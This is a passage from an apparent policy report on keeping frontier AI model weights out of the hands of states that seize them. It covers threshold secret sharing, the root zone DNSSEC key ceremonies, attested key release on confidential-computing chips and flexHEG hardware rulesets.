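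A signature can authorise chips to run a model until Friday, after which it is useless to a thief. Decryption produces readable weights, which a thief can use forever. A custody arrangement would therefore probably need both secret sharing for stored weights and threshold signatures for everyday permissions.

### Choosing the threshold

Shamir noticed that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. For a robust scheme, he recommended *n* = 2*k* − 1, where *n* is the number of key holders and *k* is the number needed to reconstruct the key. With nine holders the threshold is five, so it takes five hostile holders to seize the model and five to block access to it.

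A threshold of six, the rule in Forethought's proposal for an international project, gives more weight to preventing seizure. Suppose each of the nine holders has a 10% chance of turning hostile over the life of the arrangement, independently of the others. The chance that at least six turn hostile, enough to seize control, is about 0.006%. Four hostile holders are enough to block, since only five would remain, and the chance of at least that many is about 0.8%.

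Those numbers depend heavily on the assumption that governments change independently, but governments often change together. The same war, economic crisis or wave of authoritarian politics can hit many of them at once, and one powerful country can pressure all its allies in the same month.

Both risks rise if there is a 5% chance of a common shock that raises every holder's probability of turning hostile from 10% to 60%. If the shock comes, there is about a 48% chance that six or more holders turn hostile. The overall seizure risk is then 0.95 × 0.006% + 0.05 × 48%, or about 2.4%, which is nearly 400 times the earlier figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the shock. The risk of blocking rises to 5.3%.

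| Threshold (of 9) | Seizure, independent | Blocking, independent | Seizure, with shock | Blocking, with shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 5.3% | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| 8 | 0.00001% | 23% | 0.35% | 26% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 61% | 0.05% | 63% |

If holders fail independently, raising the threshold from five to seven of the nine makes seizure about 300 times less likely. With the shock, it makes seizure only about three times less likely. Even requiring all nine to agree leaves a 0.05% risk of seizure, about eight times the risk with a six-of-nine threshold and no shock. It also gives the members a 63% chance of losing access to their own model.

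Choosing holders with less in common reduces the risks of both seizure and blocking, whereas raising the threshold reduces the risk of seizure but increases the risk of blocking. Suppose the designer keeps five holders who are exposed to the shock and finds four whom it can't reach, perhaps because they belong to a different alliance and depend on different suppliers. With the threshold still at six, the risk of seizure falls from 2.4% to about 0.2%, and the risk of blocking falls from 5.3% to 3.1%.

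All these inputs are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real values. The calculation also assumes that hostile holders cooperate. Six governments that turn hostile for different reasons may refuse to pool their shares, so the seizure figures are probably too high for any given set of inputs. Blocking doesn't require cooperation, because four governments can each refuse on their own even if they detest each other.

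### Who should hold the shares

How many shares each government can obtain matters more than who formally holds them. Suppose using the model requires six of nine shares, and the holders are a seemingly varied group of three states (the United States, Britain and Japan), three AI companies, and three individuals living in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil. If all three companies are American, Washington has one share of its own and can put legal pressure on four other holders. With their shares, it would be one short of seizing the model and could block anyone else from using it.

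**States** can guard a share well, and they have diplomats and intelligence services to tell them what is happening abroad. But their own regimes may also change, and a government may use its share to bargain for something else, such as a trade concession.

**Companies** understand what they are being asked to unlock, and they lose money when a model is down, so they are unlikely to refuse without a reason. But they have to obey the government where they operate, as Anthropic did when it received the June directive, so a company is a useful second check on a government mainly if it is subject to a different one.

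*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute could each approve or refuse every computation needed for a safety test. The trial kept Anthropic's weights and the institute's biology questions private, and the test took less than two hours once everything was in place. This two-of-two arrangement covered a single evaluation between willing partners, who had not yet scaled it up to the largest models.

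**Courts** seem well suited to judging whether a government is still lawful. But a domestic court is a poor choice against executive aggrandizement, because the leader may pack it first and so gain control of its key share. A foreign court is outside the leader's control, but it would need a legal basis for ruling on another country's constitution and would have to be able to rule within hours.

International bodies can offer legal immunity for their staff and premises, but their independence depends on who appoints their leaders and funds them. If the nine governments that hold the other shares also control the body, giving it a tenth share adds very little protection.

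**Individuals** in several countries are easy to appoint and replace, and an election or coup doesn't automatically change who holds the keys. But individuals are also the easiest holders to coerce. Police can detain a holder at an airport, and criminals can threaten a holder's family. Keeping the holders' names secret would make coercion harder, but then outsiders couldn't check that the holders were independent, or even that they existed.

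A designer can combine these groups so that no single group can reconstruct the key. One way is to split the key into two numbers that add up to it, then share the first among states and the second among individuals, with a separate threshold for each group. An attacker who captured every state would still lack the second number. But either group can block reconstruction on its own.

Shamir's method also allows unequal votes. In his example of a company, each vice-president gets two shares, every other executive gets one, and the president gets three, which is enough to sign a cheque alone. A project could allot shares according to members' contributions, but with a threshold of six out of nine, any member who receives four shares has a permanent veto.

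### The key to the internet's root zone

The closest working precedent protects the internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has tampered with the answers. The chain of signatures ends in a single key for the *root zone*, the top level of the system. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) looks after that key. An affiliate of ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates internet names, runs IANA.

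The root zone key-signing key (KSK) sits inside tamper-resistant devices at two sites in the United States. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven Crypto Officers to take part before staff can switch on a device and use the key. Seven other people hold shares of a master key that protects the backups, and any five of them can rebuild it if the devices fail. To guard against someone keeping a copy at the start, a device generates the master key internally and exports it only as shares, and the policy forbids any one person or organisation ever to hold the whole key.

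The arrangement involves 21 people, including seven officers at each site. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists them under 17 countries, including Zimbabwe, China, Chile and Iceland, and no country has more than one officer at either site. No one directly affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign (the American company that maintains the root zone file) can serve. Only four of the original holders from 2010 are still in place, so the arrangement has had to replace most of its people even without political upheaval.

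IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) claims that the chance of enough people colluding to misuse the key is below one in a million, assuming that 5% of them are dishonest. The 2025 edition keeps the claim. Requiring three of seven officers is not enough to reach that figure, because at 5% each, the chance that at least three are dishonest is about 1 in 270. The rest of the protection comes from requiring other people, such as the ceremony administrator and an internal witness, to open rooms and safes. Staff fill several of these roles, and the calculation treats them as independent even though they share an employer and a government.

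IANA usually uses the key four times a year, at public ceremonies with witnesses and a livestream. Two disruptions occurred in early 2020, neither caused by anyone hostile.

A broken safe delayed a Root Key Signing Key ceremony by four days in 2020. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reports that staff in El Segundo, California, found the faulty mechanism the day before the ceremony planned for 12 February. The devices holding the key were in the safes. Repairs began on 14 February, and the next day Kim Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that workers had opened the safe and were fitting a new lock. The ceremony took place on 16 February, and the service was not interrupted.

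The pandemic then produced a common shock of the kind in the calculation above. By the end of March, flights were becoming scarce and some holders had withdrawn because of government or company restrictions. Davies wrote in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020) that IANA was no longer highly confident of reaching its normal quorum.

Each officer has a physical key to a deposit box, and the smartcard or other credential inside the box activates the device. IANA's fallback options therefore included having three officers send in their keys, or drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) replied on a mailing list that using the credentials without the officers there would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), the final plan was for staff to stand in for four officers who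 had sent in their keys. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* records that the ceremony on 23 April produced signatures for three calendar quarters instead of the usual one, so the next ceremony could wait until February 2021.

This was a sensible way to keep the internet running, and IANA was open about it. But it also warns custody designers that people can set a safeguard aside quickly and with good intentions. Within weeks, a rule requiring three people from outside ICANN and its affiliate gave way to an arrangement in which staff of those two organisations had the keys. A government could present a seizure as the same sort of emergency measure.

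Because their deposit boxes can be drilled, the foreign officers probably couldn't stop American authorities from opening three boxes and using the signing key if staff cooperated. The boxes are in Virginia and California, and under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), staff hold the second key that each box needs. The smartcards share a PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes. The devices can destroy the signing key if they detect tampering, as APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains, but that doesn't help against someone who uses the proper credentials. The officers abroad could still raise the alarm. For a nine-party AI model, the equivalent mistake would be to store all nine shares in the host state, alongside the chips.

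Independent people can also rely on the same equipment. IANA generated a new root key in April 2023 and then abandoned it. Verisign explains that the key would have remained in use after support for the hardware ended, so the operators switched to devices from another manufacturer and generated a new key in 2024. A hidden flaw in one manufacturer's devices could have exposed the key no matter how many countries the officers came from.

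The root key has a major advantage over model weights because its operators can replace it. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* shows that the 2024 key takes over on 11 October 2026 and that its predecessor is due to be revoked in January 2027. If someone stole a root key, computers around the world could be updated to stop trusting it, but no such update would stop stolen weights from working.

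### Replacing shares without changing the key

A thief who steals one share every two years from a nine-party scheme has six after twelve years, and by then nobody may remember the first theft. *Share refreshing* prevents this slow accumulation by giving the holders new shares of the same key, so the model does not have to be re-encrypted.

Shamir's method is to draw a new random curve through the same secret. In the small example, q(x) = 5 + 2x + 6x² gives new shares of 13, 16, 14, 7 and 12. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can still recover the secret, because 39 − 48 + 14 = 5. But a thief who has old shares from holders 1 and 2 and a new one from holder 3 gets 33 − 12 + 14 = 35, which leaves 1 instead of 5 when divided by 17.

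The holders can change their shares without anyone knowing the key. Each holder draws a random curve that crosses the axis at zero and sends every other holder that holder's point on the curve. Each then adds the points it has received, and its point on its own curve, to its old share. Every share changes, but the crossing point stays the same because only zeros have been added to it.

Refreshing also lets the group drop a member. The others refresh without it, and its old share no longer works with theirs. Someone still has to make the political decision to remove the member. With eight holders left and a threshold of six, three can block instead of four, so the group should appoint a replacement quickly.

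Refreshing the shares protects the key only if enough holders destroy their old ones. In a scheme where any six of nine shares rebuild the key, six old shares from the same round still rebuild it, however many times the group has refreshed since. At least four holders therefore have to delete their old shares at each refresh. IANA makes each of its share holders prove once a year that they still have their share, but no holder can prove that they have deleted every copy of an old one.

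Refreshing the shares also doesn't stop anyone who already has the key or the readable weights from using the model. Encrypting the model again under a new key wouldn't protect copies encrypted under the old one, and a decrypted copy needs no key. Suppose six of nine governments unlock a model in March for a data centre in one of the nine countries, and that country has a coup in May. The other eight governments can refresh their shares the same night and shut the new rulers out of every future decryption. But if the data centre's machines let anyone save the readable weights, the new rulers can keep running the model.

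## Running a locked model on hardware in a host state's hands

*Confidential computing* is the main commercial technology for keeping people from copying readable weights off a working machine. The processor encrypts part of its memory, called a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), under keys that the machine's owner never has, so even an administrator who controls the operating system can't read its contents. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, SpaceXAI and Dell already use confidential computing to protect model weights on customers' own premises.

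Those customers want a working product, and the developer could sue them for breaking in. A government that has just seized power has laboratories, plenty of time and little fear of a lawsuit.

### Releasing the key to a machine

*Attestation* is a cryptographically signed report from a chip stating which hardware and software it is running. In *attested key release*, a machine gets the key to a model only after its report passes a check. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the procedure for a single developer whose model runs on a customer's hardware. With several key holders, it would go roughly like this:

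1. The holders agree on the exact software that may run the model. They compute its *measurement*, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code, and sign a policy that lists it.
2. The data centre's operator starts that software in a protected region, which asks for the key.
3. The holders' checking service sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The processor and the AI chips produce signed reports containing that number, the measurement and the security settings. An old report would contain the wrong number, so the operator can't reuse one.
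5. The service checks the signatures against the chip makers' keys. It refuses if the firmware is unexpected, a security feature is off or the maker has revoked a certificate.
6. If enough holders approve, the service encrypts the model key so that only that protected region can open it, and sends it.
7. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering queries.

A power failure clears the key from working memory, but if the holders withdraw permission, the software has to erase the key itself. The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, requires it to do so. As OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the software must renew its permission on a schedule, and if the permission lapses it must stop serving and wipe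 the key. The model's builder and a custodian both sign the policy, and a group of governments could act as the custodian by using a threshold signature.

The standard is still a developer preview. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. But the public demonstration uses synthetic attestation reports and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic check of AI chips. The tests cover the protocol's logic and provide little evidence about whether real hardware keeps the key secret. Siddique also cautions that renewal needs a suitable clock and that a state change in the software doesn't prove that it has wiped the memory.

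Protection reduces performance only slightly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with and without protection on a server with eight B200 chips. Protection slowed well-configured models by about 1–3% when answering queries, and slowed training by 10–13%. Poor configurations lost 30–40% of their speed. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, and they measured speed but did not test security. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting commands and traffic between chips. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirmed that an earlier NVIDIA mode left traffic between AI chips unencrypted.

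### Whom the key holders have to trust

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. Siddique points out that if the approved program can export weights, the protected copy can too. The key holders therefore need to review the code, but the engineers who know it best probably work for the model's current holder, whose successors the key holders are trying to keep out.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists other gaps, including a compromised administrator of the key-release service. The platform operator can also switch the machines off or cut the network, so confidential computing cannot stop the host state from blocking use of the model.

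The key holders also rely on the chip maker, whose signing keys show that a report came from a genuine chip. For example, according to Secret Network's *Trust Model*, the network's verification software accepts reports that trace back to keys from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, all American companies. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the maker knows either the key that signs a chip's reports or the secret from which the chip derives that key.

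A government with power over the maker could therefore order it to help forge reports. A machine with no protection would then pass the check, and key holders in other countries would follow every rule and still release the key. No such order is publicly known, but the US government's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic makes one easy to imagine.

This makes the technology much better suited to a change of regime in the host state than to one in the chipmaker's home state. If an American company runs its model in Norway, a new Norwegian regime can't give orders to NVIDIA, but a new American one can. Requiring reports from two makers under different governments would help, but there are few makers to choose from. Arm, which is based in Britain, has its own design for a protected region, but Sakurai found no production hardware for it in 2026.

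Outsiders also struggle to check the chips for hidden weaknesses. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, calls it a major step forward but concludes that proprietary components still make it hard to analyze. The study also finds that the system encrypts most of the data but not always the information around it.

### When the attacker has the machine

In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that work against current protected regions if the attacker can physically reach the machine. They broke two separate guarantees, as Sakurai describes:

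- **Confidentiality.** An attacker could read protected memory, which is where attested key release puts the model key.
- **Attestation.** On Intel's current server technologies, an attacker could also extract the key that signs reports and forge new ones.

Forgery is the more serious failure for a custody arrangement because it could trick key holders into sending the model's key to a machine that doesn't protect it. Help Net Security notes that a signature made with a stolen chip key looks the same as one made by the chip itself.

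A proper fix requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for them. Intel once sold a consumer version that resisted this class of attack but discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

The industry has responded by trying to prove who manages a machine as well as what it is running. AMD can issue special signing keys to registered cloud providers. Intel lets owners sign certificates for their own machines, and Sakurai proposes a similar certificate that works across several makers' hardware. These measures make sense for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the cloud company employs guards and has a reputation to protect.

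They help much less if the new rulers have captured the organisation that manages the machines. The certificate would still be accurate, because the machines would still belong to the same national data centre. Sakurai's design explicitly excludes attackers who can get at the organisation's own machines. NVIDIA likewise excludes physical attack from what its system protects against, and the model developer Cohere's *Security Model* lists deep physical access as a remaining risk.

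The Proof of Cloud Alliance's approach is closer to shared custody. Several independent organisations jointly keep a public register of which chip is at which location. Members may witness machines in person, and adding a machine to the register takes a majority vote. Governments could run a similar register and remove a captured site from it. That would stop future key releases to the site, but its machines might already have the key.

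### Enclosures that show tampering and enclosures that react to it

Better physical protection would make these attacks harder. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes tamper-evident enclosures for AI chips, which show that someone has opened them, from tamper-responding enclosures, which permanently disable the chip before the intruder can extract its secrets.

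Tamper evidence deters covert adversaries, who have something to lose if inspectors catch them. An elected leader who is slowly dismantling checks may leave the seals alone to keep good relations with the partners. Coup leaders who have sent troops into the data centre won't care about a broken seal, so only an enclosure that reacts to tampering can hold them back.

Seals also work better for monitoring large amounts of computing than for protecting weights. Petrie and Aarne want tamper evidence to ensure that nobody can interfere with a *large number* of devices unnoticed, but a weight thief needs very few. A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a two-terabyte model fits on eleven chips, or two eight-chip servers.

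Suppose the thief opens two of the 12,500 servers in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Inspectors who check a random 1% of the servers have about a 2% chance of finding a broken seal. To have a 90% chance, they would need to check more than two-thirds of the servers. Confining the weights to a few heavily protected servers would be better, though that limits how many people can use the model at once.

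Chips that disable themselves when they detect tampering may also do so by mistake, which could block legitimate use of the model. If one chip in a thousand fails this way each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips loses 100 a year, or about two a week. That loss is probably tolerable because the partners still have the encrypted model and their shares of its key, whereas a false alarm in a self-destructing nuclear weapon would destroy the weapon.

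Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with these enclosures built in would displace unprotected ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began serious work. If that work began in November 2026, the change would come between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding protection to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker might find the added part easier to separate from the chip.

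Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are fairly optimistic about the related problem of verifying compliance with rules for AI development in data centres. They think states could do this after a few years of serious effort, using purpose-built hardware and a data centre that all sides have checked. Verification succeeds if it exposes a violation, but custody of weights fails at the first successful theft, even if everyone finds out.

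### Delaying a state and stopping it

A state can take captured machines to its own laboratories, practise on identical chips and ruin hundreds of them without much concern. A prudent designer would assume that the state will eventually extract any secrets still inside, and would make sure the key is gone by then.

Suppose permission lasts 24 hours and the machines last renewed it at six on Friday evening. Plotters seize the data centre at midnight, and the partners refuse the next renewal. The protection has to hold for the 18 hours until the permission expires. After that the machines contain no key, and years of laboratory work on them won't recover the model. The plotters can't prevent this by cutting the network, because the permission expires without any message from abroad. But they could try to interfere with the clock, so it needs as much protection as the key.

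In this case a short delay is enough to stop the attack. Executive aggrandizement is harder to stop, because the partners may keep renewing permission for years while the government's engineers quietly study spare machines. The engineers can then attack at a time of their choosing, while the model is running.

Even then, a delay has some value. If breaking in takes six months, open models may have caught up, and the new rulers may get little more than they could have downloaded. That makes the loss of this one model less worrying, but it also limits how much the lock achieved.

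### Keeping readable weights away from the host

Other arrangements avoid giving one captured site the whole model in readable form. The table compares them with attested key release.

| Arrangement | Cost in use | Seizure it guards against | Who can still block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested key release in the host state | About 1–3% for answering queries, 10–13% for training | Administrators and remote intruders; physical attackers for a limited time | The host, the key holders, the chip maker |
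| Computing on secret-shared weights | Thousands of times slower in a 2023 test | Capture of too few sites to rebuild the weights | Any party whose shares the computation needs |
| Splitting the model across sites | Slower answers, more sites to run | Capture of one site, unless its new rulers can retrain the missing parts | Any site without a duplicate |
| Serving only from third countries | Little loss of speed, heavy dependence on foreigners | Capture of sites at home | The provider and every government it has to obey |

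Encrypted computation gives the strongest protection. With homomorphic encryption, a machine calculates on encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted answer that only a key holder can read. Secure multi-party computation runs the model with its weights split into shares across several machines, so new rulers who took one machine apart would find nothing useful.

Speed is the obstacle. PUMA is a system in which three computers run a model on shares. When researchers at Ant Group tested it in 2023 with LLaMA-7B, a small model of seven billion weights, each token (a word or part of a word) took about five minutes. An ordinary graphics card produces tens of tokens a second with a model that size, so PUMA was roughly ten thousand times slower, partly because it ran on general-purpose processors.

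At that rate, a 500-token answer takes nearly 42 hours. Later systems are faster, but even a fiftyfold improvement would mean a 50-minute wait, and frontier models are at least a hundred times larger than the one tested. PUMA's computers were also on a fast local network, whereas machines in three countries would lose more time to network delays. The method could suit a rare, very sensitive calculation, but it is too slow for a model that a government uses all day.

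**Splitting the model** between countries is far cheaper. A model computes in layers, so a site in Norway could run the first third of them, one in Canada the second and one in Japan the last. For each token, data would travel at least 25,000 kilometres round the loop. Light in a fibre covers that distance in about an eighth of a second, which limits a conversation to about eight tokens a second. A 500-token answer would take just over a minute, but the sites can handle many conversations at once, so their chips don't have to sit idle.

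Retraining from a captured third remains a risk, and any one site can still stop the model. The partners could keep a copy of each third at a second site, which would give them six sites to guard. An attacker would then need to capture both sites holding the same third to block the model, or three sites holding different thirds to seize it.

Training is harder to divide in this way because common methods of distributed training give every site a complete copy of the model. Harack and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that developers will be able to train large models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Even then, a custody designer would need a method that leaves no site with a complete copy.

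**Serving from third countries** uses ordinary technology. People in the holder state send queries abroad and get answers back. The weights never enter its territory, so troops who seize every data centre there will not find the model.

People who use a model have to expose their data to whoever runs it. NVIDIA markets confidential computing partly as a way to avoid this. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that a New York judge ordered OpenAI to give news organisations twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI could do because the conversations were on its servers. A defence ministry would be reluctant to leave its questions where a foreign court could demand them.

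Moving the servers abroad doesn't necessarily put them beyond the holder's law either. An opinion piece, Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, points to the American CLOUD Act, which can require a provider subject to American law to disclose data it stores abroad. New rulers who can arrest a company's executives could also order them to bring the weights home. Foreign servers therefore protect the model only if nobody within the rulers' reach can retrieve it, so the operators and the keys must be abroad too.

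## Limits that chips enforce, and who may change them

New rulers who can't unlock a model still have the chips and can use them to run an open model or train a replacement. Limits built into the chips would apply to any model, including one that didn't exist when the arrangement began. But someone must be able to update those limits as AI changes, and a new regime may inherit a say in the updates.

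### Licences and caps

An *operating licence* is a signed, time-limited permission without which a chip stops or slows down. The chip stores the licensor's public key, which lets it check signatures but not make them, and has a clock to tell when a licence expires. It doesn't need an internet connection, because staff can bring in new licences on a memory stick. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists offline licensing among the mechanisms worth pursuing alongside more ambitious hardware.

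A licence turns the whole chip on or off, whatever it is used for, while caps restrict only some uses. A *cluster cap* limits how many chips can work together, for example by letting each chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed set of others. A *compute cap* limits the total arithmetic in one training run. The chips have to keep a running total for each model, or a developer could split a long run into short ones that each stay under the limit.

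Suppose each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and the partners want to prevent training runs of 10²⁶ operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips could finish such a run in 12 days. If the chips could work together only in groups of 1,000, the run would take more than three years. A cap on cluster size does much less to restrict the use of a model that already exists, since a two-terabyte model fits on eleven B200 chips.

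### The flexHEG design

The most detailed proposal for enforcing such limits is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. In Petrie and Aarne's version, a small *guarantee processor* next to each AI chip monitors whether the chip's work follows agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects the chip and processor from tampering. The rules are software, so the parties can change them without replacing the hardware, and the design is open source so that outsiders can look for backdoors.

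A guarantee processor would be easy to fool if it relied on data the AI chip reports about its own work. Petrie and Aarne therefore put it directly on the path that data takes to and from the chip. One way is to replace the network card, which other companies might be able to do without the chipmaker's help.

They suggest that developers would probably accept an extra 1–2% in cost ordinarily, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, because data centres built between 2025 and 2030 may still be used for AI development after that. A version built into the chip would miss that date by their own estimates. Firmware changes would be quicker, but they depend on the chips' existing physical security.

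Someone could also sabotage the devices in the factory. A companion report by Aarne and Petrie, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), proposes intensive testing of a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If 1,000 devices were sabotaged, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. But someone stealing model weights would need only about 16 sabotaged devices, and the chance of the sample including any of those is below 2%. The report also proposes cameras, inspectors from several blocs, and random allocation of devices to buyers so that a saboteur couldn't predict where the sabotaged ones would end up.

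### Proving compliance and blocking forbidden work

Agreements could use this hardware in two ways. Under *verification*, chips produce signed evidence of what they have computed, and governments decide how to respond to a violation. Under a *ruleset*, the chips themselves block forbidden computations.

If new rulers started a forbidden training run under a verification agreement, their partners would learn about it, or at least notice that evidence had stopped arriving. The partners could respond with sanctions or by dropping the limits themselves, but the run would continue. Under a ruleset enforced by the chips, the run wouldn't start unless the new rulers had first defeated the hardware. A ruleset therefore needs an enclosure that disables the chip when someone breaks in, while seals that show tampering may be enough for verification.

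Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chip could get its next licence only after auditors have received evidence that its earlier work complied with the rules. New rulers could withhold the evidence, but their chips would then stop working when the current licences ran out.

A more basic weakness of rulesets is that a chip can examine a computation but not what people do with the result. The same program could sort medical records for a hospital or informants' reports for the secret police. Aarne and Petrie doubt that chips could enforce every useful rule locally, at least for some time. They suggest banning the training of certain dangerous models and expecting developers to share test results for other powerful models. A custody arrangement could use such rules to limit the scale of what new rulers train, but it couldn't rely on them to prevent political abuse of a permitted model.

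### How the rules would change

Aarne and Petrie outline a basic procedure for changing a ruleset:

1. A small group of *approvers*, probably major states or blocs, signs each new version of the rules. A change needs every approver's signature. The factory puts their public keys into the guarantee processor.
2. Each version has a limited lifetime, for example three months. The chip's clock keeps track of it.
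3. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.
4. If a version expires without a replacement or an extension, the chip locks. In a more advanced design, it falls back to a *baseline ruleset*, a restrictive set of rules that still allows some computing.

Requiring every approver's signature makes it hard for one group of states to turn the rules against another. It also lets the approver least worried about a risk decide whether the chips guard against it. Smaller countries could share an approver, which would give them some influence without adding dozens of vetoes.

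The rules could require a supermajority vote to change instead of unanimity. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist any system that doesn't let them block changes, because the others could agree on a rule that slows down a type of chip that only one state uses. The advantage of a supermajority is that, after a change of regime in one state, the other members could tighten the rules without the new rulers' consent. But each government would have to accept that the others might use that power against it.

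Expiry dates force everyone to update. Without them, a state could delay installing a stricter version until the others had done so and then be the only one still able to do the forbidden work. But expiry dates also let an approver threaten everyone by refusing to sign the next version until it gets what it wants. The extension rule removes much of that leverage.

If a single approver can grant extensions, it could cheat by signing the strict new version in public, then secretly extending the old version for data centres that haven't installed the new one. The chips in those data centres have no way to detect that a newer agreement exists.

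Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures for an extension and having chips report which version they are running. A state could still claim that some of its chips were lost in transit and run them at a secret site. Another option is to keep each approver's signing key inside a device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions. The details are still a research question.

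The baseline ruleset would make expiry less drastic. It might allow any computation on a small enough cluster, and certain models that the approvers had permanently cleared. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because no later vote could take that computing away. They expect the ruleset to be very hard to build into early versions.

If the baseline permanently cleared a frontier model for use, it could undermine custody, because new rulers could keep running the model after every other permission had expired. Even an exemption for small clusters would let them do this if it covered eleven powerful chips and they had readable weights. A custody designer would have to set the exemption well below eleven chips or keep the frontier weights encrypted.

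### Limits on future rules

David Dalrymple, who proposed the original flexHEG vision, wanted to restrict future rulesets as well. For example, the first ruleset could prevent any later one from making chips report their users to the authorities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first report in the series that includes Petrie and Aarne's work, concludes that key parts of this vision are probably infeasible at first, technically and politically. Writing code that recognises a rule designed to disadvantage one country is much harder than writing code that compares two numbers.

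A *ratchet*, which lets the rules change in only one direction, is simpler. Aarne and Petrie discuss one that only lets the rules become more permissive. The easiest way to build it is to let old versions run forever, so that users install an update only if it gives them something they want. New rulers then couldn't impose surveillance through an update, but nobody could force users to fix a security flaw or accept a tighter limit if the old one turned out to be too generous.

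The rules would therefore have to start very strict. After a major AI accident, for instance, governments might ban all computing jobs above a moderate size and then add exceptions as they learned what was safe. Even that limit could become too loose if better training methods made smaller jobs dangerous.

Requiring unanimous approval already prevents one new regime from loosening a cap. A ratchet that only allowed tighter rules would prevent it even if every approver turned hostile in the same crisis. But if the founders set the cap too low, no later government could raise it, however good its reasons.

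### A change of regime under these rules

Suppose five states are the approvers, each version lasts three months, and any three can extend it. A version takes effect on 1 January. On 10 January one of the five has a coup, and the new rulers want to remove the cap on training runs. The other four refuse to sign, so the cap stays.

In February researchers find a way to train dangerous models with much less computing. The other four want to lower the cap, but the new rulers refuse. When the version expires at the end of March, the four can extend a cap that they know is too high or let every chip lock, including their own. They can't easily extend it for themselves alone, because an extension is a signed message that any chip running that version would accept, and the new rulers would need only one copy.

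The veto is most dangerous if the new rulers' engineers find a flaw that frees their own chips from the rules. Fixing the flaw requires an update, which the new rulers can veto while everyone else stays bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie think that the possibility alone could make a ruleset unacceptable to important states.

The state whose regime has changed would also have to agree to its own removal as an approver, because its public key is stored in the chips and deleting that key would take an update that the state has to sign. The founders would therefore have to include, in the first version of the rules, a way to suspend an approver.

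Operating licences can apply to particular chips, so they are better suited to stopping one state. The outcome depends on how many licensors must sign. The table shows what happens if one of five licensors has changed regime.

| Signatures each chip needs | What the changed state can do alone | Refusals needed to stop its chips |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | Keep its own chips running | The other four can't stop them |
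| Three of five | Neither keep its chips running nor stop anyone else's | Three of the other four |
| Four of five | Neither keep its chips running nor stop anyone else's | Two of the other four |
| All five | Shut down everyone's chips | Any one of the other four |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that nobody can disable a user's chips unless all of those states agree. This protects well against one government bullying another, but is useless against new rulers who can sign their own licences. Requiring signatures from four of five states works better here, though the changed state would then need only one ally to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. A designer could also make a state's signature invalid for chips on its own territory, so that only its partners could license them.

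Licences can also expire much sooner than updates. In the example, the new rulers have about 80 days before their version of the rules expires, whereas a licence might run out within a day. All of this assumes that the enclosures can withstand attack by a state with its own laboratories.

### When breaking the agreement pays

A state may also leave openly, or cheat and accept that the others will eventually notice. Aarne and Petrie model this with two rival states or blocs, each of which can keep to the agreement or try to win an AI race by breaking it first. Once one side's violation is discovered, the other abandons the limits too.

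They set the value of a working agreement at 1 for each side. Losing the race and a catastrophe that harms both sides are each worth 0. The expected value of breaking the agreement first is then

value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance of winning after breaking it first

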